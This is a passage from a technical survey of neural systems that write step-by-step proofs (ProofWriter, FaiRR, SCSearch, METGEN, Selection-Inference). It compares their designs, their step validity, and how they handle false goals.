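The comparison may slightly favour the iterative version, because some training worlds imply statements deeper than 3 and only the iterative version learns from all of a world's implications. But this could hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points.

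The all-at-once version's answers are correct far more often than its proofs. At depth 5 in the open world, it answers 93.7% of the questions correctly but gives a correct proof for only 35.1%. With a smaller T5, the figures are 98.9% and 24.4%. So in most of these cases, the model cannot have reached its answer through the proof.

The iterative version writes one step at a time and does not receive the question, and the depth test doesn't show which of these differences from the all-at-once version matters. Tafjord and colleagues also ran an experiment in which neither version receives a question and both must list everything that follows from a world. On closed worlds like those in training, the all-at-once version produces exactly the right list 92.5% of the time and the iterative version 98.8%. On worlds that require deeper reasoning, the figures are 44.6% and 93.9%. The all-at-once version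 therefore struggles with deeper problems even when there is no goal to leak. It still makes few individual errors, with an F1 of 94.5%, but the deeper worlds have longer lists and a single mistake makes the whole list count as wrong.

### What "faithful" means for ProofWriter

Tafjord and colleagues call the iterative proofs faithful because the model actually took every step in them to reach the answer. Faithfulness to the process does not guarantee that the steps are valid. The approach works in these simple worlds because the model rarely gets a one-step inference wrong.

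The all-at-once version offers no such guarantee, so Tafjord and colleagues checked its proofs by turning each step into a separate question. If a proof derives a conclusion from two facts and a rule, they give the model only those three sentences and ask whether the conclusion is true. Nearly all correct proofs within the training depth pass this check. At depth 5 in the open world, 35.1% of the questions get a correct proof, but only 16.4% get one that is correct and also passes the check. The model answers such one-step questions almost perfectly, so they attribute failed checks to wrong intermediate conclusions. Like EntailmentWriter with science facts, the model often cites the right premises and then writes a conclusion that does not follow from them.

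The iterative version derives everything it can before looking for the answer, so the growing list of statements can exceed the 512 tokens that T5 accepts by default. It also has every fact and rule in its input when it writes a conclusion, and it writes the conclusion before citing the premises, so nothing makes the conclusion depend on the premises it cites.

### FaiRR: choosing first, then concluding

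Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, found cases where this weakness appears to cause errors. They gave iterative ProofWriter the rule that blue people are quiet and the fact that Chris is blue, and it correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they added the fact that Steve is blue, the model cited the same two sentences as before but concluded that "Dave is quiet". The input doesn't mention Dave, but the name occurs in the worlds on which ProofWriter was developed.

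Sanyal and colleagues chose worlds in which ProofWriter had already made errors, so the example shows that such errors can happen but not how often. Still, an irrelevant sentence changed a conclusion even though its stated premises stayed the same. The model's input did not include a goal, so a goal could not have caused the error.

FaiRR prevents this kind of interference by dividing a step among three separately trained models:

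1. The **rule selector** reads the goal, all the facts and all the rules, and picks one rule or signals that the search should stop.
2. The **fact selector** reads the goal, the chosen rule and all the facts, and picks the facts that the rule needs.
3. The **knowledge composer** reads only the chosen rule and facts, and writes the conclusion.

The selectors are classifiers based on RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but does not generate it, so they can only pick existing sentences. The composer is a T5 model. For the last step about Charlie, it would receive the facts that Charlie is big and that Charlie is young, and the rule that anyone big and young is quiet. It could not mix in a fact about Erin, because its input would not contain one. Once the rule selector stops, a simple program searches the conclusions for the goal or its negation.

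To test robustness, Sanyal and colleagues replaced words in the test worlds with words that do not occur in the training data, keeping the required reasoning the same. For example, "Charlie" might become "Paul", or "blue" might become "soft". They made five new versions of each world for each kind of change.

| Proof accuracy (%) | ProofWriter (iterative) | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| Original worlds | 99.7 | 98.8 |
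| New names | 88.4 | 95.9 |
| New attributes | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| New names and attributes | 93.4 | 94.3 |

FaiRR does much better with new names, especially in longer proofs (85.7% against 67.8% at depth 3). Sanyal and colleagues take this as evidence that ProofWriter relies on accidental patterns involving the familiar names. But ProofWriter does better with new attributes. It also does better when both names and attributes are new than when only the names are, which would be surprising if unfamiliar words were the whole problem.

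FaiRR's composer also makes mistakes with unfamiliar names. In one case, it correctly applied a rule about a janitor and a racer but wrote that "the janitor likes the race". When Sanyal and colleagues retrained only the composer on worlds with new names, proof accuracy on such worlds rose from 95.9% to 97.6%. Retraining only the rule selector raised it to 96.7%, and retraining only the fact selector did not help. These wording errors each affect a single sentence and are easy to trace because each module has a narrow job.

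FaiRR is also about 3.5 times faster than iterative ProofWriter. On one dataset of questions up to depth 5, FaiRR took an average of 0.28 hours per depth level, while ProofWriter took about an hour at every level. Both of FaiRR's selectors receive the goal, so it can skip irrelevant inferences, and almost all the inferences it makes belong in the proof. Its composer's input is also short.

However, FaiRR sometimes stops too soon. This accounted for 80% of a sample of 50 errors, and the rest were wrong inferences. In the open-world depth test with the smaller T5, FaiRR proved 68.1% of depth-5 statements, compared with 82.3% for iterative ProofWriter and 24.4% for the all-at-once version. Deriving everything is slow, but it ensures that no inference is skipped because it was wrongly treated as irrelevant.

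Yang and colleagues point out that FaiRR would be hard to apply to real text because it requires every sentence to be either a fact or a rule. EntailmentBank's sentences do not divide clearly into facts and rules.

### SCSearch: a search over pairs of statements

Bostrom and colleagues applied the same restriction to EntailmentBank's science facts in 2022. Their system, SCSearch, treats any two statements as possible premises. It has three separately trained parts:

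- The **step model**, a T5 with 3 billion parameters, reads two statements and writes a conclusion. It does not receive the goal.
- The **heuristic** reads two statements and the goal, and scores how promising the pair is.
- The **goal test** reads a conclusion and the goal, and estimates the probability that the conclusion entails the goal.

The heuristic and the goal test are both based on DeBERTa, another model that reads text without generating it. Bostrom and colleagues trained the heuristic on premise pairs from the reference trees, each combined with the tree's goal. They made negative examples by replacing one premise in a pair with a random statement from elsewhere in the dataset, so the heuristic learns to prefer pairs that fit together and are useful for the goal.

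SCSearch begins by placing every pair of given facts in a queue, ordered by the heuristic's score. It then repeats the following steps up to 20 times:

1. Remove the highest-scoring pair from the queue.
2. Let the step model write a conclusion from the pair.
3. If the conclusion is new, apply the goal test, and stop if the probability exceeds 0.81.
4. Otherwise, pair the new conclusion with every given fact and every earlier conclusion, and add these pairs to the queue.

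The eruption example from EntailmentBank shows how this works. It has four facts, including the distractor about lava, so the queue starts with six pairs. The scores below are made up:

```
Goal: Eruptions can kill plants

ITERATION 1
Queue:       sent2 + sent5   0.90
             sent4 + sent5   0.75
             sent2 + sent4   0.40
             (three pairs with sent1, all below 0.20)
Premises:    Eruptions produce ash clouds
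             Ash clouds block sunlight
Conclusion:  int1: Eruptions block sunlight
Goal test:   0.15, so the search continues

ITERATION 2
Queue:       sent4 + int1    0.95   (new)
             sent4 + sent5   0.75
             (seven more pairs)
Premises:    Plants die without sunlight
             Eruptions block sunlight
Conclusion:  int2: Eruptions can cause plants to die
Goal test:   0.93, so the search ends
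```

In the first iteration, the heuristic uses the goal to rank the pair about ash clouds above the pairs about lava. The step model receives only the two sentences about ash clouds and writes "Eruptions block sunlight". The word "sunlight" can only come from those sentences or from what the model learned in training. The goal test rejects the conclusion because blocking sunlight does not by itself amount to killing plants. The program removes the used pair and adds four new ones, which leaves nine pairs for the second iteration.

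SCSearch has to derive a sentence that another model classifies as entailing the goal, whereas EntailmentWriter only has to output the label `hypot`. When SCSearch succeeds, the program traces that sentence back through its premises to produce the tree.

If the heuristic had ranked sent4 and sent5 highest, the step model might have generated the conclusion that ash clouds can kill plants. Combined with the fact that eruptions produce ash clouds, this would also have led to the goal. The resulting tree would be valid but would not match the reference. Bostrom and colleagues found that their system often builds trees of this kind, so they did not score it against the reference trees.

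The choice of pairs matters a lot when there are more facts. With 25 facts, there are 300 pairs at the start, and each new conclusion adds at least 25 more, but the search can try only 20.

### A test with false goals

Bostrom and colleagues tested whether a system can prove true goals without also "proving" false ones. They combined the EntailmentBank examples with an equal number of altered ones, replacing each altered example's goal with one from another example. They chose replacements that shared many words with the original example and checked by hand that the premises did not support them. They did this for Task 1 and Task 2, with 25 facts per example in Task 2.

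For comparison, they trained a single-pass model of the EntailmentWriter type, using the same size of T5 as SCSearch. They measured its confidence in a tree as the average log-probability of the $L$ tokens in the string:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where each probability also depends on the input. A model that had learned what sound trees look like should be less confident when it writes a tree for a false goal.

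They also trained a single-pass classifier on equal numbers of true and false goals. It first outputs a verdict, T or F, and writes a tree only if the verdict is T.

The results include AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true goal scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| System | True goals reached, Task 1 (%) | True goals reached, Task 2 (%) | AUROC, Task 1 | AUROC, Task 2 |
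|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in order of creation | 33.5 | 5.3 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Search by word overlap | 19.4 | 1.8 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Search by word overlap, including the goal | 31.7 | 26.5 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Learned heuristic without the goal | 28.2 | 7.9 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Learned heuristic with the goal | 45.0 | 47.4 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| SCSearch (the same heuristic, more training for the step model) | 48.8 | 52.9 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
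| Single-pass classifier | 100 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Single-pass confidence | – | – | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The single-pass classifier has a perfect score for proving true goals, but the score only measures whether it wrote T. The confidence measure is more informative because it comes from a model trained in the ordinary way, without false goals. Its AUROC values of 0.57 and 0.62 are barely better than chance, so the model can write a tree for a false goal with about as much confidence as for a true one.

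Average confidence is a crude measure because it depends on labels, punctuation and wording as well as on the inferences. A better way of using the model's probabilities might separate the goals more clearly. But the result fits the training data, in which every goal is provable.

Newer models also write proofs of false statements, though they are far more capable and are free to object. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested ten language models on false mathematical statements. GPT-5, the strongest of them, produced a proof in 29.0% of cases. Models that were better at mathematics tended to do this less often, with a correlation of −0.62. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models still frequently claimed to prove false statements based on recent research papers, even though the best model in the study scored 98% on that year's USA Math Olympiad.

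The results for the different heuristics show why SCSearch doesn't hide the goal completely. On Task 2, the learned heuristic reaches 7.9% of true goals without access to the goal and 47.4% with it. A simple count of shared words improves from 1.8% to 26.5% when the goal's words are included. The step model doesn't receive the goal in any of these cases, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing better premises.

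### How many steps are valid

Bostrom and colleagues also measured step validity. They sampled 100 steps from each of three systems' runs on true Task 2 goals, mixed them together, and had three annotators rate every step without knowing which system produced it. A step counted as valid if its conclusion followed from its premises with minimal extra knowledge.

| System | Step validity (%) |
|---|---|
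| Single-pass model | 65.0 |
| SCSearch, step model trained only on EntailmentBank | 74.0 |
| Full SCSearch | 82.3 |

The 17-point difference between the single-pass model and the full system is unlikely to be due to chance, but only about half of it comes from the design. The full system's step model was also trained on about 120,000 examples of combining two sentences by substitution, taken from Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues' 2021 work, while the single-pass model was not. Without this extra training, SCSearch leads by only nine points, a gap that could be due to chance given 100 steps per system. It is unclear how much of the nine points comes from hiding the goal, because SCSearch also works in steps and hides the unused facts.

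The additional data are still an advantage of the approach. A model that only combines two sentences can learn from any collection of single inferences, whereas a model that writes whole trees needs whole trees, which are expensive to produce.

Small differences in step validity matter because one invalid step can ruin a tree. If each step is valid with probability $v$, independently of the others, a tree with $n$ steps is free of errors with probability $v^n$. For a collection of $N$ trees with sizes $n_1, \dots, n_N$, the expected share without errors is

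$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v^{n_i}.$$

With the sizes of EntailmentBank's 340 test trees, the calculation goes as follows. Trees with six or more steps count as having seven.

| Steps in tree | Share of trees (%) | Free of errors at 82% validity (%) | Free of errors at 65% validity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6 | 82 | 65 |
| 2 | 24.7 | 67 | 42 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 55 | 27 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 45 | 18 |
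| 5 | 8.2 | 37 | 12 |
| 6 or more | 15.0 | 25 | 5 |
| **All trees** | **100** | **58** | **35** |

These averages agree with Bostrom and colleagues' estimates of about 58% for SCSearch and 35% for the single-pass model. They are estimates rather than counts of valid trees. Errors probably cluster, since a bad conclusion tends to make the steps that use it invalid too. The invalid steps would then fall in fewer trees, leaving more trees free of errors than the formula predicts. The single-pass model's Task 2 trees are also short, averaging 2.2 steps, which would raise its figure somewhat.

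### What SCSearch gives up

If a user only wants to know whether a goal is true, the single-pass classifier is the better system. Its AUROC is 0.97 on Task 1 and 0.95 on Task 2, compared with 0.91 and 0.85 for SCSearch. But it outputs its verdict before it writes the tree, so the tree cannot be the basis for the verdict, and the model can output T followed by a nonsensical tree.

SCSearch also reaches only about half of the true goals. This understates how many it can reach, because Bostrom and colleagues set the goal test's threshold high to avoid false positives. Of the hand-labelled conclusions that the test accepted, 95.8% did entail the goal, but the test accepted only 65.7% of all those that entailed it. For example, it did not accept that "Sugar is soluble in water" entails that sugar cubes dissolve in water. A slightly lower threshold on the full task would let SCSearch accept about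 80% of the true goals, but about one in five of the goals it accepted would be false.

People find this boundary hard to draw too. The annotators who labelled the conclusions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about how much a reader may fill in before another step is needed.

The limited coverage offsets much of the gain in validity. If SCSearch reaches 52.9% of the true goals in Task 2 and 58% of its trees are free of errors, it produces a flawless tree for about 31% of the goals. The single-pass model always produces a tree, and about 35% of its trees should be flawless. This rough comparison probably underrates SCSearch, since the goals it reaches are likely to have smaller trees. Even so, SCSearch may not explain many more goals correctly than the single-pass model does. Its main advantage is that it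 produces no tree when it fails to reach the goal, so the trees users see are more trustworthy.

Its mistakes are also easier to find, because each conclusion depends only on two visible sentences. A reader can check a step without considering the rest of the input.

### Forced combinations and compounding errors

SCSearch's step model does not receive the goal, so it cannot copy from it, but it can still use patterns from its training. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, show how strong such patterns can be. They removed one premise from each of a set of EntailmentBank trees and trained a single-pass model to supply it. The model recovered 56% of the missing premises when it received the goal and the other premises. Without the goal, it should have been unable to tell what was missing, but it still recovered 32%. The researchers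 think it had learned which key words tend to be absent from such examples.

Many of the step model's own errors come from merging two premises that don't belong together, which Bostrom and colleagues call indiscriminate unification. In one example, the model was given the premises that earthquakes can change the earth's surface and that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly", and it concluded that an earthquake "changes the earth's surface rapidly". This is true, but neither premise gives the speed of the change. In another case, the model treated geothermal energy as if it were the only renewable resource and substituted it for the general term.

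The training data probably encourage this. Every training example for the step model has two premises that yield a conclusion, so the model is never trained to decline to draw one. ProofWriter's iterative model, by contrast, can output "None" when nothing follows. Bostrom and colleagues suggest adding examples of incompatible premises or making the heuristic more selective. A better heuristic would help because it chooses which premises the step model receives.

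A bad conclusion can then serve as a premise for another step. In one run, the model produced the garbled statement that offspring inherit a scar "on both knees except not both knees". It then combined this with a statement that offspring inherit a scar on the knee from their parents, and concluded that "Parents will inherit a scar on both knees", which reverses the direction of inheritance. Bostrom and colleagues report that such mistakes are rare when the premises are sound. The queue has no way to remove a bad statement, so the statement stays available for every later step.

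One of SCSearch's conclusions may help explain the unexplained date, June 2, in EntailmentWriter's new-moon proof. For the same goal, which gives the date as June 30, SCSearch's step model wrote a conclusion that also placed a new moon on June 30, and the goal test accepted it. The step model had no access to the goal, so the date most likely came from a supplied fact. EntailmentWriter may likewise have taken its date from a fact it did not cite, rather than from the goal.

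Checking each conclusion before it enters the queue can reduce the spread of errors. Sprague and colleagues added such a check to a search that works forwards from the premises and backwards from the goal. After a forward step, a second model receives the conclusion and one of the premises, and tries to reconstruct the other premise. The system keeps the step only if the model can reconstruct each premise in this way. A similar check runs in the opposite direction for backward steps. When the task was to recover a missing premise, the checks raised the share of sampled steps that human raters accepted from 40.4% to 72.5%. But the share of missing premises the system recovered fell from 39% to 14%, partly because strict checks can also remove a correctly worded conclusion that the rest of the proof needs.

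## METGEN: a separate module for each kind of inference

SCSearch uses one step model for every kind of inference, and it often merges premises that don't belong together. METGEN, which Hong and colleagues built in 2022, uses modules that each specialise in one of three kinds of inference. Forward modules write a conclusion from two premises, as SCSearch's step model does, while backward modules take a conclusion and one of its premises and write the other premise. A separately trained controller decides which sentences to combine and which results to keep.

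### Three kinds of inference

When Dalvi and colleagues sorted 100 EntailmentBank steps by the reasoning they require, three types accounted for about 90% of them. METGEN has modules for these three:

| Type | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | $\forall x \in X: P(x)$ and $a \in X$ | $P(a)$ |
| Conjunction | $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ | $P(x) \land Q(x)$ |
| If-then | $P(x) \to Q(x)$ and $P(x)$ | $Q(x)$ |

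Substitution applies what is true of a class to one of its members, conjunction merges two statements about the same thing, and if-then applies a rule to a case. Hong and colleagues' own examples, with slightly simpler wording, look like this:

```
SUBSTITUTION
  A planet's mass causes the pull of gravity on it
  + Earth is a kind of planet
  -> Earth's mass causes the pull of gravity on Earth

CONJUNCTION
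  Chemical splashing can harm the eyes
  + Chemical splashing sometimes occurs in experiments
  -> Chemical splashing in experiments can harm the eyes

IF-THEN
  If one thing requires another, the other is important to it
  + Star formation requires nuclear fusion
  -> Nuclear fusion is important to star formation
```

The logical forms describe the training examples, but the modules are T5 models and can write sentences that don't follow those forms. Even the conjunction example does not fit its formula exactly, because the splashes that harm people's eyes might not be the ones that happen in experiments.

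The line between substitution and if-then is also blurry. "Every planet has gravity" means the same as "if something is a planet, it has gravity", so the two types differ mostly in wording. Hong and colleagues labelled 400 training steps by hand and put 53% under substitution and 21% under if-then. Among the same three types in Dalvi and colleagues' sample, the shares were 47% and 37%. The choice of steps may explain some of the difference, but the two groups probably also drew the line in different places.

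The modules train first on artificial inferences made from Wikipedia sentences (about 24,000 for substitution, 443,000 for conjunction and 97,000 for if-then), and then on EntailmentBank steps. A program finds the Wikipedia sentences with hand-written grammatical patterns, a method Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues developed for their 2021 deduction models. EntailmentBank doesn't record the type of each step, so Hong and colleagues trained a classifier on their 400 labelled steps and used it to label the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of 275 development steps.

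METGEN has two versions. One uses six separate models, one for each inference type and direction. The other uses a single model that receives the type and direction as a prefix, such as "deductive substitution:", and it scores almost as well while being much smaller.

### Working backwards from the goal

The backward modules reverse the three forms:

| Type | What the module receives | What it writes |
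|---|---|---|
| Substitution | $P(a)$ and $a \in X$ | $\forall x \in X: P(x)$ |
| Conjunction | $P(x) \land Q(x)$ and $P(x)$ | $Q(x)$ |
| If-then | $Q(x)$ and $P(x) \to Q(x)$ | $P(x)$ |

For example, the backward if-then module would receive the conclusion that nuclear fusion is important to star formation and the rule about requirements, and write that star formation requires nuclear fusion. In the substitution example, the module would have to write a general statement about planets from one about Earth's gravity. In the conjunction example, it would write that chemical splashing sometimes occurs in experiments.

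Only the backward conjunction step is logically valid. The other two are guesses, since a fact about Earth doesn't establish a fact about all planets, and something can be important without being required. Guessing a premise that would explain a conclusion is called abduction. A guess is acceptable here because METGEN still has to prove the new sentence. In the eruption example, a backward step from the goal and the fact that plants die without sunlight could produce "Eruptions block sunlight", which then becomes the new goal.

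The backward modules need the goal, or a sentence derived from it, while the forward modules receive only two premises. Because of the backward modules, Yang and colleagues class METGEN with the systems that have access to the hypothesis when they write intermediate conclusions. Content from the goal can do less harm in a backward step than in EntailmentWriter's conclusions, as long as the search proves the new sentence.

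### The controller

METGEN tracks its progress as a state, which consists of a target to prove and the sentences available to prove it. After a forward step, METGEN removes the two premises from the state and adds the conclusion. After a backward step, it removes the fact that the step used and replaces the target with the new sentence.

The controller uses ALBERT, a language model that reads text without generating it. It reads the target and all the available sentences together, and gives three kinds of score:

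- A **fact score**, $G_{\text{fact}}(s_i)$, between 0 and 1, estimates how useful a sentence is for the target.
- A **step score** rates each possible pair of sentences (a forward step) and each pairing of the target with a sentence (a backward step). The scores for all the possible steps add up to 1.
- A **state score** estimates whether a state is worth pursuing.

For a state $R$ with $n$ available sentences, the state score is

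$$G_{\text{state}}(R) = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_{\text{fact}}(s_i) + (1-\lambda)\, g(R),$$

where $g(R)$ is a score for the state as a whole and $\lambda$ is a weight that the controller learns. The average of the fact scores favours states with few distractors.

Unlike EntailmentWriter, the controller trains on bad conclusions as well as good ones. A program runs a module on the correct premises from a reference tree and compares the output with the reference conclusion. If BLEURT rates the two as similar enough, the resulting state $R^+$ counts as good, and otherwise it becomes a bad state $R^-$. The training procedure then minimises

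$$\max\big(0,\; G_{\text{state}}(R^-) - G_{\text{state}}(R^+) + 0.1\big),$$

which is zero only when the good state scores at least 0.1 higher than the bad one.

This teaches the controller to reject some of the modules' mistakes, but the controller cannot check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A forward step removes the premises from the state, so the controller has to score the new conclusion without them. It can learn to recognize sentences that look false, garbled or irrelevant, but an invalid conclusion that is true and on topic would be much harder to detect.

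### One iteration of the search

METGEN uses beam search over states. The full eruption example has five facts. Leaving out the distractor that plants have green leaves gives four, which allow six forward steps and four backward steps. In this illustration, with made-up scores and sentences, the search tries two steps and keeps two states:

```
Goal: Eruptions can kill plants

1. SCORE THE STEPS
   sent2 + sent5   forward    0.41
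   goal - sent4    backward   0.33
   sent4 + sent5   forward    0.12
   (seven more, 0.14 in total)

2. RUN THE MODULES ON THE BEST TWO STEPS
   sent2 + sent5
     substitution  Eruptions block sunlight
     conjunction   Eruptions produce ash clouds
                   that block sunlight
     if-then       Ash clouds produce eruptions
   goal - sent4
     substitution  Eruptions are a kind of plant
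     conjunction   Eruptions can kill plants
     if-then       Eruptions block sunlight

3. SCORE THE STATES AND KEEP THE BEST TWO
   A  0.86  Target:     Eruptions can kill plants
            Available:  sent1, sent4,
                        "Eruptions block sunlight"
   B  0.81  Target:     Eruptions block sunlight
            Available:  sent1, sent2, sent5
   (four more, all below 0.75)
```

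METGEN runs all three modules on each selected step and uses the state scores to choose which output to keep, rather than choosing a type of inference in advance. States A and B lead to the same tree, but in the next iteration A needs a forward step from sent4 and the new conclusion, while B needs one from sent2 and sent5.

The real search first removes facts with very low scores. It then tries the best 10% of steps from each state, keeps ten states, and runs for at most five iterations on Task 2. With 25 facts there would be 325 possible steps, so even the best 10% would produce nearly 100 sentences from a single state. Each iteration adds one step, so Task 2 trees can have at most five steps. In the test set, 15% of the reference trees are larger.

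At the end, a program links each state's target to the available sentence that BLEURT rates as most similar, and METGEN returns the tree with the highest score. Hong and colleagues' published algorithm sets no minimum similarity for this link, so METGEN can still stop too early. SCSearch, by contrast, returns a tree only if a conclusion passes its goal test.

This seems to have happened with the hypothesis that heat passes from hot chocolate to a spoon through conduction. The reference tree uses 11 facts and 8 steps, and establishes that the spoon touches the chocolate and that metal conducts heat. METGEN correctly inferred that hot chocolate is a source of heat and that a spoon will become hot if heat is conducted to it. It then inferred the hypothesis without showing that the spoon touches the chocolate.

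### How often the steps are valid

Three students rated 100 steps from each system's Task 2 trees. They called a step valid only if its conclusion followed from the premises and did more than repeat them. The other categories were missing premises, unsupported conclusions and repeated premises.

| Rating of the step | EntailmentWriter (%) | METGEN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 38 | 70 |
| Missing premise | 17 | 2 |
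| Unsupported or repeated premise | 45 | 28 |

Both systems used T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, and METGEN's controller added another 220 million. The difference in valid steps is far too big to be due to chance, and the students' judgements agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.85).

Missing premises almost disappear, as expected if they come from uncited facts in the input. METGEN's forward modules receive only two premises, so they have no third fact to draw on. The drop in missing premises accounts for 15 of the 32 points by which valid steps increase. The other 17 points come from fewer unsupported conclusions and copies. For these errors, the controller's ability to discard bad outputs may matter as much as the restricted input. The extra training data could also have helped.

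METGEN's 70% rating and SCSearch's 82% aren't comparable, because the two groups of raters applied different standards. A single-pass model got 65% in the SCSearch study and 38% in the METGEN study, though the SCSearch study used a larger model.

### Stepwise generation without modules

METGEN differs from EntailmentWriter in several ways at once, so Hong and colleagues also trained a stepwise version of EntailmentWriter. Following the iterative version of ProofWriter, it writes one part of the linearised tree per run, such as `sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight;`, and joins the parts at the end. As in the original, a single T5 model both selects the premises and writes the conclusion, without separate modules, inference types or a controller.

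The students judged whole trees for 100 test questions:

| System | Valid trees, Task 1 (%) | Valid trees, Task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, single-pass | 46 | 26 |
| EntailmentWriter, stepwise | 47 | 35 |
| METGEN | 53 | 39 |

On Task 2, writing one step at a time accounts for 9 points of the 13-point gap between EntailmentWriter and METGEN. On Task 1, which has no distractors, it accounts for only 1 of 7. This suggests that stepwise generation mainly helps the model choose among many facts, perhaps because each run selects premises for only one step. Stepwise generation also gets the leaves of Task 2 trees perfect more often, in 40.9% of trees compared with 35.0% for EntailmentWriter.

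With 100 questions, differences of four or even nine points could be due to chance. On the full test set, the stepwise version leads the single-pass model by less, with 25.0% against 23.2% in Overall AllCorrect on Task 2. Yang and colleagues made the same change in their own code and found a bigger gain, from 27.1% to 31.8%, averaged over five training runs. Stepwise generation alone therefore seems to help when there are distractors, although most trees are still invalid.

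METGEN's advantage over EntailmentWriter is much larger in single steps than in whole trees. With 70% of steps valid, the calculation used for SCSearch gives about 41% of trees without errors, close to the 39% that the students accepted. For EntailmentWriter, with 38% of steps valid, the same calculation gives only 14%, well below the actual 26%. Its invalid steps probably cluster in the larger trees, where additional errors make no difference because one already makes the tree invalid.

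### What each part contributes

Hong and colleagues removed or replaced parts of METGEN to see how the results changed. They measured the modules' accuracy on the 275 labelled development steps and Overall AllCorrect on the Task 2 test set.

| Version | Accuracy on single steps (%) | Overall AllCorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with six models | 81.0 | 28.0 |
| Full system without backward steps | – | 27.0 |
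| Similarity heuristic instead of the controller | – | 3.2 |
| Six models, no Wikipedia training | 79.5 | 27.8 |
| Six models, Wikipedia training only | 43.6 | 23.5 |
| One model with types, no Wikipedia training | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| One model without types, no Wikipedia training | 76.0 | 25.9 |

Removing the inference types lowers the score by 1.5 points, or about five of the 340 test trees. Hong and colleagues call the types crucial, but the effect is small for the idea METGEN is named after. Part of it may come from having more candidates to choose from rather than from specialisation. With types, the system writes three sentences for every step it tries and the controller picks among them, while a model without types presumably writes only one.

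The controller matters far more. Replacing it with a heuristic that scores a state by the average BLEURT similarity between the available sentences and the target lowers the Task 1 score from 37.0% to 28.8%. The effect is much larger on Task 2, where the heuristic finds exactly the right leaves for only 3.2% of the questions, compared with 48.6% for the controller. Similarity to the target is a poor guide to relevance because a fact deep in the tree may share no words with the target, while a distractor may share many.

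The controller can also compensate for weak modules. When trained only on Wikipedia, the modules get fewer than half of the steps in the development set right, yet METGEN still matches about as many reference trees as the single-pass EntailmentWriter does with a T5 model of the same size.

Removing backward steps lowers METGEN's score by only one point on Task 2 and 0.8 points on Task 1. Most of its performance comes from forward steps, in which the module that writes the conclusion is not given the goal.

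### What METGEN costs

METGEN needs hand-written patterns for each type of inference, more than half a million artificial training examples and hand-labelled steps. When it is trained on all of EntailmentBank, the Wikipedia data add only 0.2 points on Task 2. They seem more useful when trees are scarce. With 1% of the training trees (about 13), METGEN scores 14.7% on Task 2, compared with 10.0% for the best baseline.

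The three types were also chosen by hand for school science. About a tenth of the steps in Dalvi and colleagues' sample need another type of inference, such as putting events in order, and METGEN has no module for them. Hong and colleagues suggest changing the set of modules for other subjects, but this would require writing new patterns and labelling new steps.

METGEN's steps each have exactly two premises, so it cannot match the 26% of test trees that contain a step with more than two. It matches 28.0% of all test trees on Task 2, which is about 38% of those it could match.

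The restriction can also make trees longer. In one example, the hypothesis is that He, Ne and Ar have similar properties. The annotators used two steps, one of which combines four facts about the noble gases and their chemical symbols. METGEN used four steps, two of which only collect the symbols into a list. METGEN's tree is valid but scores zero, and a reader has to read two extra conclusions that explain very little.

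METGEN's main practical advantage over the original EntailmentWriter is that it is smaller. The single-model version has 9% as many parameters as the 11-billion-parameter EntailmentWriter, yet scores 27.7% on Task 2, compared with EntailmentWriter's 25.6%. On Task 3, where the retriever often misses necessary facts, METGEN scores 8.6% and EntailmentWriter 2.9%. Yang and colleagues later reached 33.3% on Task 2 with a T5 model of the same size as METGEN's, without using inference types, Wikipedia data or hand-labelled steps.

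## Selection-Inference: choosing premises by label before inferring

METGEN and SCSearch use small models trained to rank pairs of sentences, whereas Selection-Inference uses a large general-purpose language model to choose as many premises as each step needs. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) described a version that needs only a few examples in its prompt. Later that year, Creswell and Shanahan built a second version from models fine-tuned for each job. In both versions, the part that chooses premises can pick only existing sentences, and the part that draws conclusions receives only the chosen sentences. As in FaiRR and SCSearch, conclusions are therefore drawn without access to the goal.

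### One model, two prompts

The first version uses a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family. Each step takes two stages:

1. **Selection.** The prompt contains five worked examples, followed by the available facts and the question. The model has to supply the premises for one inference, in the form "[fact]. We know that [fact]. Therefore,".
2. **Inference.** A second prompt contains five examples of premises with their conclusions, followed by the selected facts and the word "Therefore". The model writes one new sentence. This prompt leaves out the question and all the other facts.

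A program adds the new sentence to the context so the next selection can use it. The program repeats this for a fixed number of steps and takes the last conclusion as the answer.

At first, Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selection freely, and it often made up facts. One of their chain-of-thought outputs shows how this can happen. The context includes the facts that Greg is a frog and is white, that Brian is a rhino and is green, and that Julius is a frog. Asked for Julius's colour, the model wrote that Julius is a frog, that Brian is a frog and that Brian is green, and concluded that Julius is green. Only the premise that Brian is a frog is false. A single wrong name is enough to turn a real fact into an invented one, and the rest of the reasoning follows sensibly enough from it.

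Their solution was to stop generating the selection. The model instead scores every sentence $c$ in the current context $C$ by how probable it would be as the next piece of text, and the program takes the best one:

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \sum_{j} \log p(w_j \mid \text{examples}, C, q, s, w_{<j}).$$

Here $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of $c$, $q$ is the question, and $s$ is whatever the program has selected so far for this step. The program appends $c^{*}$ to $s$ and repeats the scoring to find the next premise. It cannot select "Brian is a frog", however high the model's probability for that sentence, because the sentence is not a candidate. Choosing three premises from 20 sentences takes about 60 scores, although a model can score the tokens of a known sentence in parallel, which is faster than generating them.

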